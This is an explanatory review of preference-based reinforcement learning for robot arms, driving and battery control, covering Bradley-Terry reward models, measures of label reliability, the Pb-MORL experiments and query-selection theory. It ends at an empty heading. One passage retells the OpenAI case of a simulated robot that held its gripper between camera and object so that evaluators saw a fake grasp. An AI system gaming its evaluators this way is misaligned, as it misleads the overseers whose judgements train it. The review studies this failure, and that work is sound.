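# Learning from human preferences in robotics, driving and energy systems: how reliable the feedback is

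## How machines learn from human judgements, and what makes a label reliable

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a controller from people's judgements of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the controller (of a robot arm, a car or a building's battery, for example) learns by trial and error, and a hand-written formula, the reward, scores each step. Training adjusts the policy, the rule by which the controller picks its next action, to increase the total reward. The policy is usually a neural network. In the preference-based version, people watch two short stretches of recorded behaviour, called segments, and say which is better. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict their answers, and its output replaces the hand-written reward. Researchers have applied the method to robot manipulation, autonomous driving and energy management. In all three,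 the controller's behaviour depends on people's answers, which can be good in one sense and bad in another.

### Why the reward is hard to write

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Anyone can see whether the egg came out right, but the reward has to be computed from the robot's sensor readings, and no sensor measures whether an egg is scrambled. Engineers sometimes add a sensor that comes close to measuring the result they want. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, mention accelerometers that detect an opening door and thermal cameras that detect pouring. Rewards are also hard to write for a hand with many fingers, because the fingers can touch an object in many patterns and objects differ in shape. Lin, Sachdev and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-to-Real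 Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Based Dexterous Manipulation on Humanoids*, address this by splitting a task into contact goals and object goals. For passing an object between hands, the first goals are that one hand touches the object, the object arrives near the other hand, and the other hand touches it. They still had to cover each simulated object with virtual stickers that mark useful places for the fingers.

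Driving has many goals at once, and the people with a stake in the drive weigh them differently. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear, passenger comfort and effects on everyone outside the car. Knox and colleagues also checked whether nine published driving rewards score a car that crashes halfway to its destination lower than a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine scored the crashing car higher. This can happen with a simple reward, such as one point per 100 metres and a 20-point penalty for a collision. A ten-kilometre trip that ends in a wreck at the halfway mark then earns 50 − 20 = 30 points, while the parked car earns zero. A larger penalty would correct this ranking but might make another one wrong. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) traces part of the problem to adding many separate terms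 into one number, which loses their order of priority.

Battery wear is hard to score step by step because it depends on whole cycles of charging and discharging. In the standard model, the damage from a cycle grows exponentially with its depth. Selling five per cent of the charge at noon may complete a shallow cycle or a deep one, so the damage can't be judged from that step alone. Srinivasa, Deulkar and colleagues (2026), in *Degradation-Aware Frequency Regulation of a Heterogeneous Battery Fleet via Reinforcement Learning*, therefore give the controller a substitute reward at every step and count the true cycles only when they evaluate the result. The reward may also include trading profit. In *Deep reinforcement learning-based joint real-time energy scheduling for green buildings* (2025), the designers choose scaling coefficients to weigh the wear of stationary and car batteries against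 the money earned from price swings.

Designers mostly settle such numbers by trial and error. All eight driving teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had written a formula and then tuned it until the trained car behaved acceptably. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) reports that this is still the norm among practitioners. The backflip reward in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) took two hours to write. It multiplies a backward-roll term by a sum of other terms with weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05, which can't be derived from the idea of a backflip. Yet a person who sees two attempts can usually tell at once which is more like a backflip, and preference learning relies on people being able to recognise behaviour that they would struggle to specify.

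### The training loop

Learning from ratings and rankings predates deep learning's success in control, but Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind gave it the form that most later work uses. Four years later, Lee and colleagues published PEBBLE, an algorithm that needs fewer answers from people because it reuses old experience, and it has become a standard baseline.

1. The policy controls the robot, car or battery, usually in simulation, and the computer stores what happens. An untrained policy moves more or less at random, which leaves a labeller little to judge. PEBBLE therefore starts with a spell of exploration in which the policy earns reward only for reaching situations unlike those already in the store.
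2. The program picks pairs of segments to show. The rule for picking them goes by the name of query selection. The simplest rule picks at random. Christiano's team trained several reward models on different samples of the answers and picked the pairs on which the models disagreed most. PEBBLE offers a further rule, which picks the pairs whose predicted answer is closest to a coin toss.
3. A labeller compares the two segments. In the 2017 experiments the clips lasted one to two seconds and a typical answer took three to five. The labeller could choose the first clip, the second, "equally good" or "cannot tell". The recorded answer is the preference label.
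4. The reward model trains on all labels collected so far.
5. The policy trains on the reward model's output with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. PEBBLE also rescores everything in the store with the new reward model, since the old scores came from a model that no longer exists.
6. The process returns to the beginning. The improved policy now produces behaviour on which the reward model has had little training, and people judge that as well. Without these fresh answers the policy can drift towards behaviour that the reward model overrates.

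The computer stores a label as two numbers that add up to one: (1, 0) if the labeller chose the first segment, (0, 1) for the second and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. Christiano's team left out pairs that the labeller could not compare. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a method for robot manipulation, stores such pairs as (0.5, 0.5), while *S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2024) defines only the two clear answers. Storing these pairs instead of discarding them changes what the reward model learns, because a (0.5, 0.5) label pushes it to score the two segments equally, even if the labeller only meant that the camera angle was bad.

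### From answers to a reward

To turn answers into a reward, nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $R_A$ for the reward model's score of segment A, added up over all its time steps, and $R_B$ for the same sum over segment B. The assumed chance that the labeller prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}$$

Only the difference between the sums matters. Equal sums give a chance of one half, and the chance climbs towards one as the difference grows. Chess ratings work in the same way: the gap between two players' Elo points predicts how often one beats the other. Training then looks for the scores that make the recorded answers as probable as possible, by making the cross-entropy loss small. For a single label $(y_A, y_B)$ the loss is

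$$L = -\left[\,y_A \ln P(A \succ B) + y_B \ln P(B \succ A)\,\right]$$

Suppose a labeller compares two segments, A and B, each showing three steps of a gripper reaching for a cup. The reward model scores the steps of A at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, a sum of 1.5, and the steps of B at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, a sum of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that the labeller chooses A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73 per cent. If the labeller chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31, and training raises A's scores and lowers B's. If the labeller chooses B, the loss is −ln 0.27 = 1.31, and training lowers A's scores and raises B's by a larger amount. Training adjusts the scores in proportion to the gap between the label and the prediction, which is 0.27 if the labeller chooses A and 0.73 if the labeller chooses B. When the reward model already ranks a pair correctly, a mistaken label therefore changes the scores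 more than a correct one.

The formula assumes that people err often when two segments are nearly equal and almost never when one is far better. Because people also press the wrong key, Christiano's team assumed that one answer in ten is random, however large the difference. This keeps the predicted probability of either answer at 5 per cent or more, so a single absurd label adds at most −ln 0.05, about 3, to the loss. Researchers usually keep the formula's other assumptions. It treats a segment's worth as the sum of the worth of its steps, which works poorly for something like battery wear, and it fits one reward to all labellers, as if they wanted the same thing.

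Researchers can also use the Bradley-Terry formula to produce labels instead of learning from them. Many benchmark tasks come with a hand-written reward, called the reference reward here. A scripted labeller, which Christiano's team called a synthetic oracle, is a program that adds up the reference reward over each segment and picks the segment with the larger total. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference learning, makes the labeller less perfect by making it flip some answers, skip some pairs, mark some as ties or give more weight to the end of a segment. The labeller can also draw its answers from the Bradley-Terry formula, with a multiplier on the difference in reward that sets how reliable it is. A multiplier of zero gives random answers, and a very large one gives no errors. *MAVRL* (2026) still generates its comparisons this way, with a multiplier of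 5 on the average reward per step, so the labeller picks a segment that leads by an average of 0.2 per step 73 per cent of the time.

Researchers use scripted labellers because a program can answer thousands of questions in seconds at little cost, and because anyone can score the finished policy against the known reference reward. But a scripted labeller that draws its answers from the Bradley-Terry formula errs in exactly the pattern that the reward model assumes. Success with it is therefore evidence about the algorithm, but not that people err in that pattern or care about what the reference reward measures.

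### What people have to do

Comparison is one of several ways to ask. The studies in robotics, driving and energy use six, and they make quite different demands.

| Feedback | What the person does | Where it is common |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Watches two segments and picks the better one | Robot arms, driving clips |
| Numerical rating | Watches one segment or drive and gives it a score | Robots, expert review of driving |
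| Live scalar feedback | Watches the machine act and sends praise or blame as it goes | Robots, game-like tasks |
| Intervention | Takes control when the machine does something unacceptable | Driving (a takeover), heating and cooling (an override) |
| Demonstration | Performs the task, or steers the machine through it | Robot arms, driving |
| Comfort report | States how warm, cold or comfortable the room feels | Buildings |

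Many researchers consider comparisons easier than ratings because the person doesn't have to decide whether a grasp deserves a six or a seven, or remember what a six meant an hour ago. However, each comparison involves assessing more behaviour. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) points out that a person must assess two hundred stretches of behaviour to give a hundred comparisons, but only one hundred to give a hundred ratings. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 141 papers, reports a known tendency to give more positive than negative scores. It also notes that people adapt their feedback to the policy they have been watching, so a seven given to a clumsy robot early in training may not mean the same as a seven given later.

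A person giving live feedback also has to keep watching and react quickly, and the algorithm has to work out which of the last few movements the praise was for.

People intervene to protect themselves or others, and the feedback is a by-product that records only whether they intervened. An intervention is fairly informative, but the lack of one could mean that the driver approved, didn't care or was looking elsewhere. How often people intervene also depends on their temperament. Knox and colleagues observe that safety drivers who take over readily can worsen a car's takeover record while improving its collision record.

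Demonstrations require the most skill. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) notes that some ways of teaching a robot presuppose experience in controlling one, and prefers rankings because anyone can give them. Algorithms generally assume that the demonstrated behaviour is the best possible by the person's own standards, an assumption that *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) states explicitly. It fits poorly when the person is nervous and new to the controls. Corrections are similar to demonstrations, but the person improves on something the machine has just done, for example by pushing a robot's arm to where it should have gone. *RLHF-Blender* (2023), an interface for collecting feedback, can turn a correction into a comparison in which the corrected version is preferred to the original.

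Comfort reports differ from the other entries in the table because the person describes their own state rather than judging the controller. A colleague can't check the answer by watching a recording. The controller affects the answer, but so do the person's clothing, the sun on the window and whether they have just climbed the stairs.

### Four tests of reliability

Researchers call feedback reliable on at least four different grounds.

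One measure of reliability is the share of a person's labels that agree with those of an error-free scripted labeller that follows a reference reward. Mu and colleagues call this the match ratio. It is quick to compute and gives a single number, but it needs a reference reward, and people are asked for labels mainly because no good one exists. It also treats the reference reward as correct whenever the two disagree. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) notes that a segment with a high score can look clumsy or roundabout to someone watching. A person who marks it down has answered sincerely and perhaps sensibly, but the match ratio counts the answer as an error.

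Inter-annotator agreement needs no reference. Several people answer the same questions, and the researcher counts how often they give the same answer. Some of that agreement is luck, and Fleiss' kappa takes the luck out:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar P - \bar P_e}{1-\bar P_e}$$

Here $\bar P$ is the chance that two labellers picked at random agree on a question, averaged over the questions, and $\bar P_e$ is the agreement expected if everyone answered at random while keeping the overall share of each answer. Suppose labellers agree 80 per cent of the time. If the answers "first" and "second" are equally common, the expected agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If the labellers are instead sorting drives into "safe" and "unsafe", and 90 per cent of all answers are "safe", the expected agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and kappa is just below zero. The correction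 therefore matters most for ratings and takeovers, where one answer dominates. Low agreement also means different things for different questions. It suggests errors when the question is whether a cup is off the table, but two people can disagree about how briskly a car should pull away, or how warm an office should be, and both be right.

Self-consistency is whether a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again later, ideally with left and right swapped. Metz and colleagues call this precision. They expect it to be highest for comparisons and lowest for demonstrations, because a demonstrator chooses from a vast number of possible movements. A stricter test checks for circular preferences. If someone prefers segment A to B, B to C and C to A, no reward function can reproduce all three answers, and the best fit gives the three segments equal scores.

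Finally, researchers can measure the performance of the policy trained on the labels. The usual measure is normalised return, which is the total reference reward that the policy collects divided by the total that a policy trained directly on the reference reward collects. A value of 0.8 means that the policy trained on labels collected four fifths as much reward as the other policy. Where no reference reward exists, researchers count successes or have people judge the finished behaviour. Policy performance matters most in practice, but it is the hardest measure to attribute to the labeller, because the algorithm, the number of labels and the random start of training also affect it. Researchers can use it to assess the labels only when they change the labels and hold the rest fixed.

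The best-known example of labels that pass some of these tests but fail another is a simulated grasp. OpenAI described a robot that had learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, the evaluators saw the scene from a single viewpoint. If ten people compared that clip with one of a real but clumsy attempt, and all ten chose the false grasp and chose it again the next day, their labels would show perfect agreement and self-consistency. A reference reward that measures the object's height would still mark every label wrong, and a policy trained on the labels would learn to fake the grasp. More labellers would not have helped, because they would have had the same view. OpenAI responded by drawing thick white lines in the scene so that people could judge depth.

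The pattern of the errors can matter more than their number. If 20 of 100 comparisons between good and bad grasps are labelled wrongly, the labels match the reference reward 80 per cent of the time, whatever the pattern. When the errors are accidental and evenly spread, each kind of good grasp is still preferred in about four comparisons out of five. The reward model underestimates how much better the good grasps are but still ranks them higher, and the policy may still learn the task well. When all 20 errors are false grasps that looked real from the labeller's viewpoint, every example of that trick in the data trains the reward model to rate it as good. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) trained policies on a crowd's answers in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* and found that agreement was no safer a guide to usefulness than the match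 ratio.

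## Simulations with error-free computed labels: energy storage and highway driving

Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), who all also worked on S-EPOA, tested a method called Pb-MORL on a simulated battery and a simulated highway in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. To keep labelling errors out of the experiments, they used a script that never makes mistakes instead of human labellers. The tasks are simple enough to work through by hand, which makes it easier to see what a person would have to do to take the script's place.

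### One policy for many trade-offs

A battery operator wants to buy little electricity and limit wear on the battery, but doing better on one goal often means doing worse on the other, so no single policy is best at both. The Pareto frontier is the set of policies that can't be improved on one goal without doing worse on another. Pb-MORL trains one policy to cover this frontier by giving it an extra input, the weight vector, which has one nonnegative number per goal, with the numbers adding up to one. With weights of 0.8 for cost and 0.2 for battery life, the policy should mostly save money and accept a fair amount of wear. An operator whose priorities change can adjust the weights without retraining the policy.

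The reward model also has one output per goal. Write $\hat R_A$ for its list of predicted totals for segment A, and $w$ for the weight vector. Pb-MORL multiplies each total by its weight, adds the products and puts the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \succ B \mid w) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot(\hat R_A-\hat R_B)}}$$

Each preference label therefore records whether segment A is better than segment B for someone who weights the goals according to a particular weight vector. The scripted labeller applies the same weights to the reference reward for each goal, discounting later steps by one per cent per step, and records a tie only if the two totals are exactly equal. In the paper's list of symbols, a label of 1 means that the second segment is better, but the labelling formula assigns 1 when the first has the larger total. Taken literally, this would train the reward model to prefer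 the worse segment, so it is presumably an error in the write-up.

Mu and colleagues prove that such answers are enough to find the frontier if the segments are long enough. The proof assumes a labeller who can judge any two segments under any weights, never contradicts an earlier answer and has no circular preferences. They acknowledge that these assumptions may fail in practice.

### A battery with two penalties

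The battery controller receives four numbers at each step: the stored energy, the current renewable generation, the demand and the market price. It outputs one number, which is positive to discharge the battery and negative to charge it. The first penalty is the cost of the electricity the system buys to meet demand or charge the battery. The second is one point for each step in which the battery discharges, as a proxy for wear.

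Suppose the demand is 10 kWh, renewables supply 4 kWh and the price is 2 per kWh. Discharging 3 kWh leaves 3 kWh to buy, so the step costs 6 and counts as one discharge. Discharging 6 kWh costs nothing and also counts as one discharge. Because the second penalty ignores depth, it encourages rare, deep discharges, even though deep cycles wear a battery most. A battery engineer who marked down a deep discharge would be right about the wear but would disagree with the error-free labeller.

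The labeller compares ten-step segments from episodes of at most 50 steps. Suppose segment A totals −12 for cost and −3 for discharges, while segment B totals −9 and −8. B is cheaper, but A is gentler on the battery.

| Weights (cost, discharges) | Score of A | Score of B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | −7.5 | −8.5 | A |
| 0.625, 0.375 | −8.625 | −8.625 | Tie |
| 0.8, 0.2 | −10.2 | −8.8 | B |

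The labeller picks A at a cost weight of 0.62 and B at 0.63. A program can easily make this distinction, but no person can feel the difference between caring 62 per cent and 63 per cent about money. Equal weights also don't mean equal importance, because the weights multiply raw totals, which depend on the units. If the price were in cents instead of euros, the cost totals would be −1,200 and −900, and B would win at any cost weight above about 0.02.

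A person labelling this pair from the raw traces would have to read a hundred numbers, ten rows of five for each segment. They would then have to work out how much electricity the system bought at each step, multiply by the price, add up the costs, count the discharges and apply the weights. The two segments may also begin with different prices and demand, so a low cost may reflect a cheap hour rather than good control. A person might also reasonably consider something the scripted labeller ignores, such as whether the battery is empty at the end.

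Showing the person the total cost and wear for each option would make the job much easier. But software can only show these totals if someone has already written the formulas for them, and those formulas are the reward that preference learning should make unnecessary. With the totals, the person only has to decide how much avoiding a discharge is worth. A costs 3 more than B and saves 5 discharges, so A is better for anyone who would pay more than 0.6 to avoid a discharge. An operator who already knows their own figure can enter it directly.

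### Driving fast, keeping right and not crashing

In the highway task, the controller receives the positions and speeds of its own car and nearby cars on a three-lane road. It can change lane to the left or right, speed up, slow down or carry on. At each step it earns up to one point for speed and one point for being in the rightmost lane, and it loses a point for a collision. Mu and colleagues used the simulator's built-in goals, which the Farama Foundation describes in *Highway*, rather than goals from drivers.

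The labeller compares segments of three or six steps. The simulator's default is one decision per second, according to the documentation of EnvPool, a software library that runs it, so the segments would last three and six seconds. (The paper puts the shorter one at five.)

Such short segments can produce labels that hardly any person would give. Take two six-step segments in the middle lane. In one, the car drives at top speed and hits another on the last step, earning 6 for speed and −1 for the collision. In the other, it drives at the midpoint of the speed range and hits nothing, earning 3 for speed and 0 for collisions. With equal weights of one third, the scores are 1.67 and 1, so the labeller chooses the segment with the crash. Ignoring the small discount, it does so whenever the collision weight is less than three times the speed weight, which is the case for three quarters of weight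 vectors if they are drawn uniformly, as Mu and colleagues assume.

The policy may still learn to avoid crashes, because it trains on long-run reward and a crash ends the drive. But the label covers only six seconds and leaves out the later driving that a crash prevents. A person who chose the slower car would lower the match ratio.

### Why the learned reward beat the true one

Mu and colleagues compare Pb-MORL with a baseline they call the oracle, which trains directly on the reference reward. Both use envelope Q-learning, an algorithm for several goals, but Pb-MORL trains on the reward model's output. They are compared on expected utility, which is the weighted reward averaged over randomly drawn weights, and hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible outcomes the policies match or beat. Hypervolume is larger when the policies are both good and varied.

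The results are learning curves averaged over five training runs. On the battery task, Pb-MORL scored higher than the oracle on expected utility and matched it on hypervolume. On the highway task, it scored higher on both. On three small benchmark games, it roughly matched the oracle on expected utility, but its hypervolume was better in one game and worse in another, where rewards are rare.

It seems odd that a learned reward beat the reward used to compute its labels. The labels can't contain any knowledge of batteries or traffic that the reference reward lacks, so the gain didn't come from human insight. They contain less information than the reference reward, since each one reduces two whole segments to "first", "second" or "tie".

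Mu and colleagues attribute the battery result to randomness and complicated dynamics, which make the true reward hard to optimise directly. On the highway, the oracle's performance rises, drops sharply and then slowly recovers. They suggest that it first learns to drive fast, then incurs collision penalties and has to explore again. They think preferences avoid this by teaching relative judgements, such as that safe overtaking is better than aggressive overtaking. But the scripted labeller has no measure of overtaking and only adds up speed, lane position and collisions, the same three numbers that the oracle receives.

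A more plausible version of their explanation is that the learned reward is easier to learn from. If a segment ends in a crash, its label applies to all six steps, so the reward model may also lower the score of the tailgating that came before. The policy would then receive a lower reward before the crash happens. Christiano and colleagues suggested in 2017 that human feedback might help in this way, and *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) found such an effect across 100 simulated tasks, where Q-learning improved faster on a reward learned from 100,000 error-free computed labels than on the true reward. However, those labels depended on how far each segment fell short of the best possible behaviour, so they included information about the future that Pb-MORL's labels lack.

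Ordinary training details could also explain the result. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula changes the scale of the reward, which can affect how well a neural network trains. Pb-MORL also uses a store of experience that keeps the reward model accurate for the current policy's behaviour, and Mu and colleagues don't say whether the oracle had one. The oracle's mid-training drop might disappear with different settings. They could have told the explanations apart by training the oracle on a rescaled reference reward, or on one averaged over six-step windows, but they report no such run.

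Later results suggest that the advantage is specific to this set-up. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) learns a separate reward model for each of several labellers with conflicting priorities. It was compared with an oracle that used the same learning algorithm as *LEMUR*, but a different one from Pb-MORL. On a simulated hopping robot, policies trained on the learned rewards achieved 81 to 97 per cent of the oracle's return. On a simulated running robot, they matched or slightly beat the oracle in the standard setting and came within 10 per cent of it when the labellers disagreed more. An oracle in these studies is therefore a baseline with the right reward, and a policy could score higher.

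### Three thousand labels a session

In each labelling session, Pb-MORL picks 300 pairs of segments and collects a label for every pair under each of ten weight vectors, for a total of 3,000 labels. A person who took three to five seconds per answer, as in the 2017 experiments, would need between two and a half and just over four hours for one session. When Adikari and colleagues labelled videos of the running robot themselves, each labeller gave 200 answers in just under half an hour. At that pace, a session would take most of a working day.

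The sessions occur every 500 iterations of the algorithm. Mu and colleagues don't say how many simulation steps an iteration contains. If each iteration is one step, the 200,000-step highway run would need 400 sessions and 1.2 million labels.

Much of this effort would be redundant for a consistent person. With two goals, the answer for a given pair changes at most once as the cost weight rises from zero to one, so ten labels do little more than locate the weight at which it changes. Asking for that weight directly would be quicker, although people may not know it either.

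When Adikari and colleagues used human labellers instead of programs, they explained the trade-off in short written instructions, telling one labeller to prefer fast running and the other to prefer calm, low-effort movement. Such instructions are much easier to follow than a weight of 0.6, but they leave each person to decide how to weigh speed against effort. The team describes the trial as a proof of concept because the labellers knew both the task and the method.

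People may also refuse to choose. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, argue that someone who can't decide between a faster drive and a safer one isn't irrational. They propose "incomparable" as a separate answer from "equally good", because it gives the algorithm information about where the goals conflict. Pb-MORL records both answers as 0.5.

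In their view, supplying the weights in advance effectively turns the problem back into one with a single goal. Under their model of how people answer, comparisons without weights can separate two goals but cannot show which is which or how strongly they conflict. With three or more goals, infinitely many different sets of rewards explain the same answers. Pb-MORL avoids this difficulty because the algorithm is given the exact weights behind every label, which would not be available if a person supplied the labels.

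### Preference weights without any labels

Some driving research uses "preference" to mean only the weights given to different objectives. Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, trained a car in CARLA, a simulator of city traffic, to adapt to a user's preferences. The user sets four weights, for aggressiveness, comfort, speed and efficiency, and nobody compares drives. A fixed reward for basic driving skills applies whatever the weights are.

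Each style has a hand-written reward. The one for comfort starts at 1.2 and subtracts penalties for abrupt changes in steering, throttle, speed and acceleration, with coefficients between 0.03 and 0.30. In training, the computer drew new random weights for the styles before every drive, and the evaluation covered 540 weight vectors. The weights changed how the car drove. On a turn at a T-junction, sideways acceleration reached 4.2 m/s² with all the weight on aggressiveness and 0.9 m/s² with all of it on comfort. On average, the car completed 57 per cent of its route.

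Surmann and colleagues also report a "preference score", the weighted sum of the four hand-written rewards. No passengers took part, so a high score means that the car followed the designers' definition of comfort, which a rider might not share. Preference weights set how a policy balances goals that someone has already defined, whereas preference labels are evidence that a program uses to work out what the goals are. If the comfort formula leaves out something that makes passengers sick, changing the weights won't fix it, but labels from passengers could reveal the problem.

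Setting weights also requires users to quantify what they want. In *Human-in-the-Loop Policy Optimization for Preference-Based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Luo and Li (2026) think it is often unrealistic to expect this in advance, and their method learns the trade-off from the person while the policy trains. Mu and colleagues hope that Pb-MORL can handle disagreement between labellers, such as those who like brisk driving and those who like cautious driving, by treating it as a difference in weights. That would first require finding out each person's weights, but in their experiments the computer draws the weights at random.

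### When error-free labels are not enough

Pb-MORL's results show that one policy can learn many trade-offs from comparisons if every answer follows a known weighted sum, but they provide no evidence that an operator's or a driver's answers would follow one.

Simulations of this kind are more conclusive when a method fails, because labelling errors can't have caused the failure. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports such a failure on simulated tasks, including one in which a robot scratches a person's itch. The reward models trained on 52,326 comparisons, and their inputs contained everything needed to work out the true reward. They predicted the answers to new comparisons with high accuracy, but policies trained on the learned rewards behaved poorly. The reward models consistently scored those policies above ones trained on the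 true reward.

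## Theory: why the most informative comparisons are the hardest to judge

People answer slowly, so most algorithms try to pick the pairs of segments whose labels will give the reward model the most information. A widely used rule for picking pairs tends to favour the ones people are most likely to get wrong, although an error-free scripted labeller can answer any of them correctly.

### Letting reward models vote

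Christiano's team used a disagreement rule in 2017 to choose which pairs to show the labeller. Several reward models, often three, predict the labeller's answers for randomly drawn pairs, and the labeller sees those whose predictions vary most. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) uses the same rule because it most reliably led to the best policies in earlier tests by Lee and colleagues.

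Suppose three reward models put the chance that a labeller prefers segment A to segment B at 20, 50 and 90 per cent. The variance of these predictions is 0.082. For another pair, they predict 93, 95 and 97 per cent, a variance of 0.0003. The program shows the labeller A and B, because any clear answer will contradict at least one of the predictions. PEBBLE's rule instead picks the pair with a predicted chance closest to 50 per cent. It would favour a pair for which all three models predicted 50 per cent, where uncertainty is greatest but the variance is zero.

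### Why the vote favours near-ties

Mu and colleagues argue in their S-EPOA paper that disagreement between reward models leads the program to choose pairs of nearly equal value. Their Proposition 1 considers two segments whose true total rewards differ by a gap, Δ. Each reward model estimates both totals with some random error and applies the logistic function σ, the S-shaped curve of the Bradley-Terry model, to the difference. According to the proposition, the variance of the resulting predictions grows as Δ shrinks.

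The slope of the curve explains why. Write ε for a reward model's error in the difference and $s^2$ for the variance of that error. If the errors are small, then

$$\sigma(\Delta+\varepsilon)\approx\sigma(\Delta)+\sigma'(\Delta)\,\varepsilon \quad\text{and so}\quad \text{variance}\approx[\sigma'(\Delta)]^2\,s^2$$

The slope, σ′(Δ), equals σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)). It is largest when the gap Δ is zero and shrinks as the gap grows. An error of 0.5 in the gap moves the prediction from 50 to 62 per cent for a tied pair, but only from 98.2 to 98.9 per cent for a pair with a gap of 4.

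| Gap in total reward | Slope | Squared slope | Chance that a Bradley-Terry labeller picks the better segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 50% (neither is better) |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.0110 | 88% |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.0003 | 98% |

When the errors are equal, the rule scores a tied pair about 200 times as high as a pair with a gap of 4, even though the tied pair is equally likely to be labelled either way.

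Mu and colleagues' own proof also covers larger errors, because it approximates the logistic function with the cumulative normal curve. Larger errors leave the order unchanged but make the preference for ties much weaker. If the errors in the difference have a standard deviation of 2, a tied pair's variance is only about six times that of a pair with a gap of 4.

### Where the assumptions may fail

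The proposition assumes that every reward model's estimates centre on the true totals, with independent errors of the same typical size. In practice, reward models usually vary more on unfamiliar behaviour. By the small-error formula, they disagree more about a pair with a gap of 2 than about a tied pair once the errors on the first pair are more than about 2.4 times as large. Reward models that learn from the same labels can also share a mistake. If all three have learned to reward a false grasp like the one in OpenAI's example, they won't disagree about it.

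The assumption of independent errors is weakest for segments that look almost the same. A reward model will make nearly the same error on both, so the errors will cancel and every reward model will predict about 50 per cent, leaving almost no disagreement. The rule should therefore favour pairs that are equal in value but different in behaviour, such as a quick, clumsy grasp and a slow, tidy one. A person can see that these differ and still not know which is better. Mu and colleagues conclude that the rule picks segments that look alike. This doesn't follow from the proposition, although they do show such a pair from a running task with a four-legged robot.

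### What happens when people judge near-ties

Mu and colleagues did the labelling themselves, but did not state how many took part. For each size of gap, they labelled 60 pairs of 1.5-second clips of simulated running and walking robots. Their labels matched the reference reward less often as the gap shrank. With 60 labels, a match ratio of 75 per cent has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so the test can establish a trend but not a precise error curve.

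The labellers' instructions closely followed the reference reward. For the two-legged walker, for example, labellers had to choose the robot that stood upright and, if that didn't settle it, the one that moved faster. Because they had little reason to disagree with the reference reward about the goal, most mismatches probably reflect differences they couldn't see. Labellers who chose their own criteria might agree with the reference reward less often, even when the reward gap was large.

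*CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with a simulated robot arm that turned a dial or hammered a nail. The labellers were again the researchers, but they could now skip pairs. The pairs had gaps of 10, 100 or 300 over 50 steps, and the labellers answered a larger share of them, and more accurately, as the gap grew. These gaps are in the units of the reference reward, so they don't correspond to the gaps in the table above. Putting a gap of 10 directly into the Bradley-Terry formula would imply 99.995 per cent accuracy.

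### Counting the person's uncertainty as well

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) had already described the conflict between informative and answerable questions in *Asking Easy Questions*. In their example, a robot must learn how fast to reach for a plate, between 0 and 10 metres per second. Asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second would halve the range, but nobody can tell these speeds apart by eye. A popular rule called volume removal picks the question expected to rule out the most candidate rewards. They proved that showing the same clip twice gets the highest possible score under this rule. The rule works in practice only because the search for the best question tends to end on a different one.

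Their alternative, information gain, subtracts the person's uncertainty from the robot's:

$$\text{information gain} = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{reward}}\big[H(\text{answer}\mid\text{reward})\big]$$

H is entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain answer. The first term measures how unsure the robot is about the person's answer. The second measures how unsure the person would be, averaged over the rewards the robot still considers possible.

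Suppose the robot thinks the person is equally likely to prefer A or B, so the first term is 1 bit. If the gap is 4 in either direction, the person's uncertainty is 0.13 bits and the label provides 0.87 bits of information. With a gap of 2 it provides 0.47 bits, and with no gap it provides none. The label also provides no information if the robot already knows that the gap is 4 and which option the person prefers, because both terms are then 0.13 bits.

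The best questions are therefore ones the person can answer easily but the robot can't predict. Such pairs should be common early in training, when the reward models are still wrong about obvious cases, and selecting pairs on which the models disagree may find them. Proposition 1 fits later stages better, when the models have learned the obvious cases and disagree mostly about near-ties. This may contribute to the decline in human guidance late in training that Metcalf and colleagues observed in their crowd experiment.

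Bıyık and colleagues recruited 15 people for simulated driving and ball-tossing tasks and 12 for a physical robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced them. They rated the information-gain questions easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour that resulted from those questions. This is better evidence about people than the researchers' tests on themselves, but the study compared information gain with volume removal rather than disagreement.

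### Finding pairs that people can tell apart

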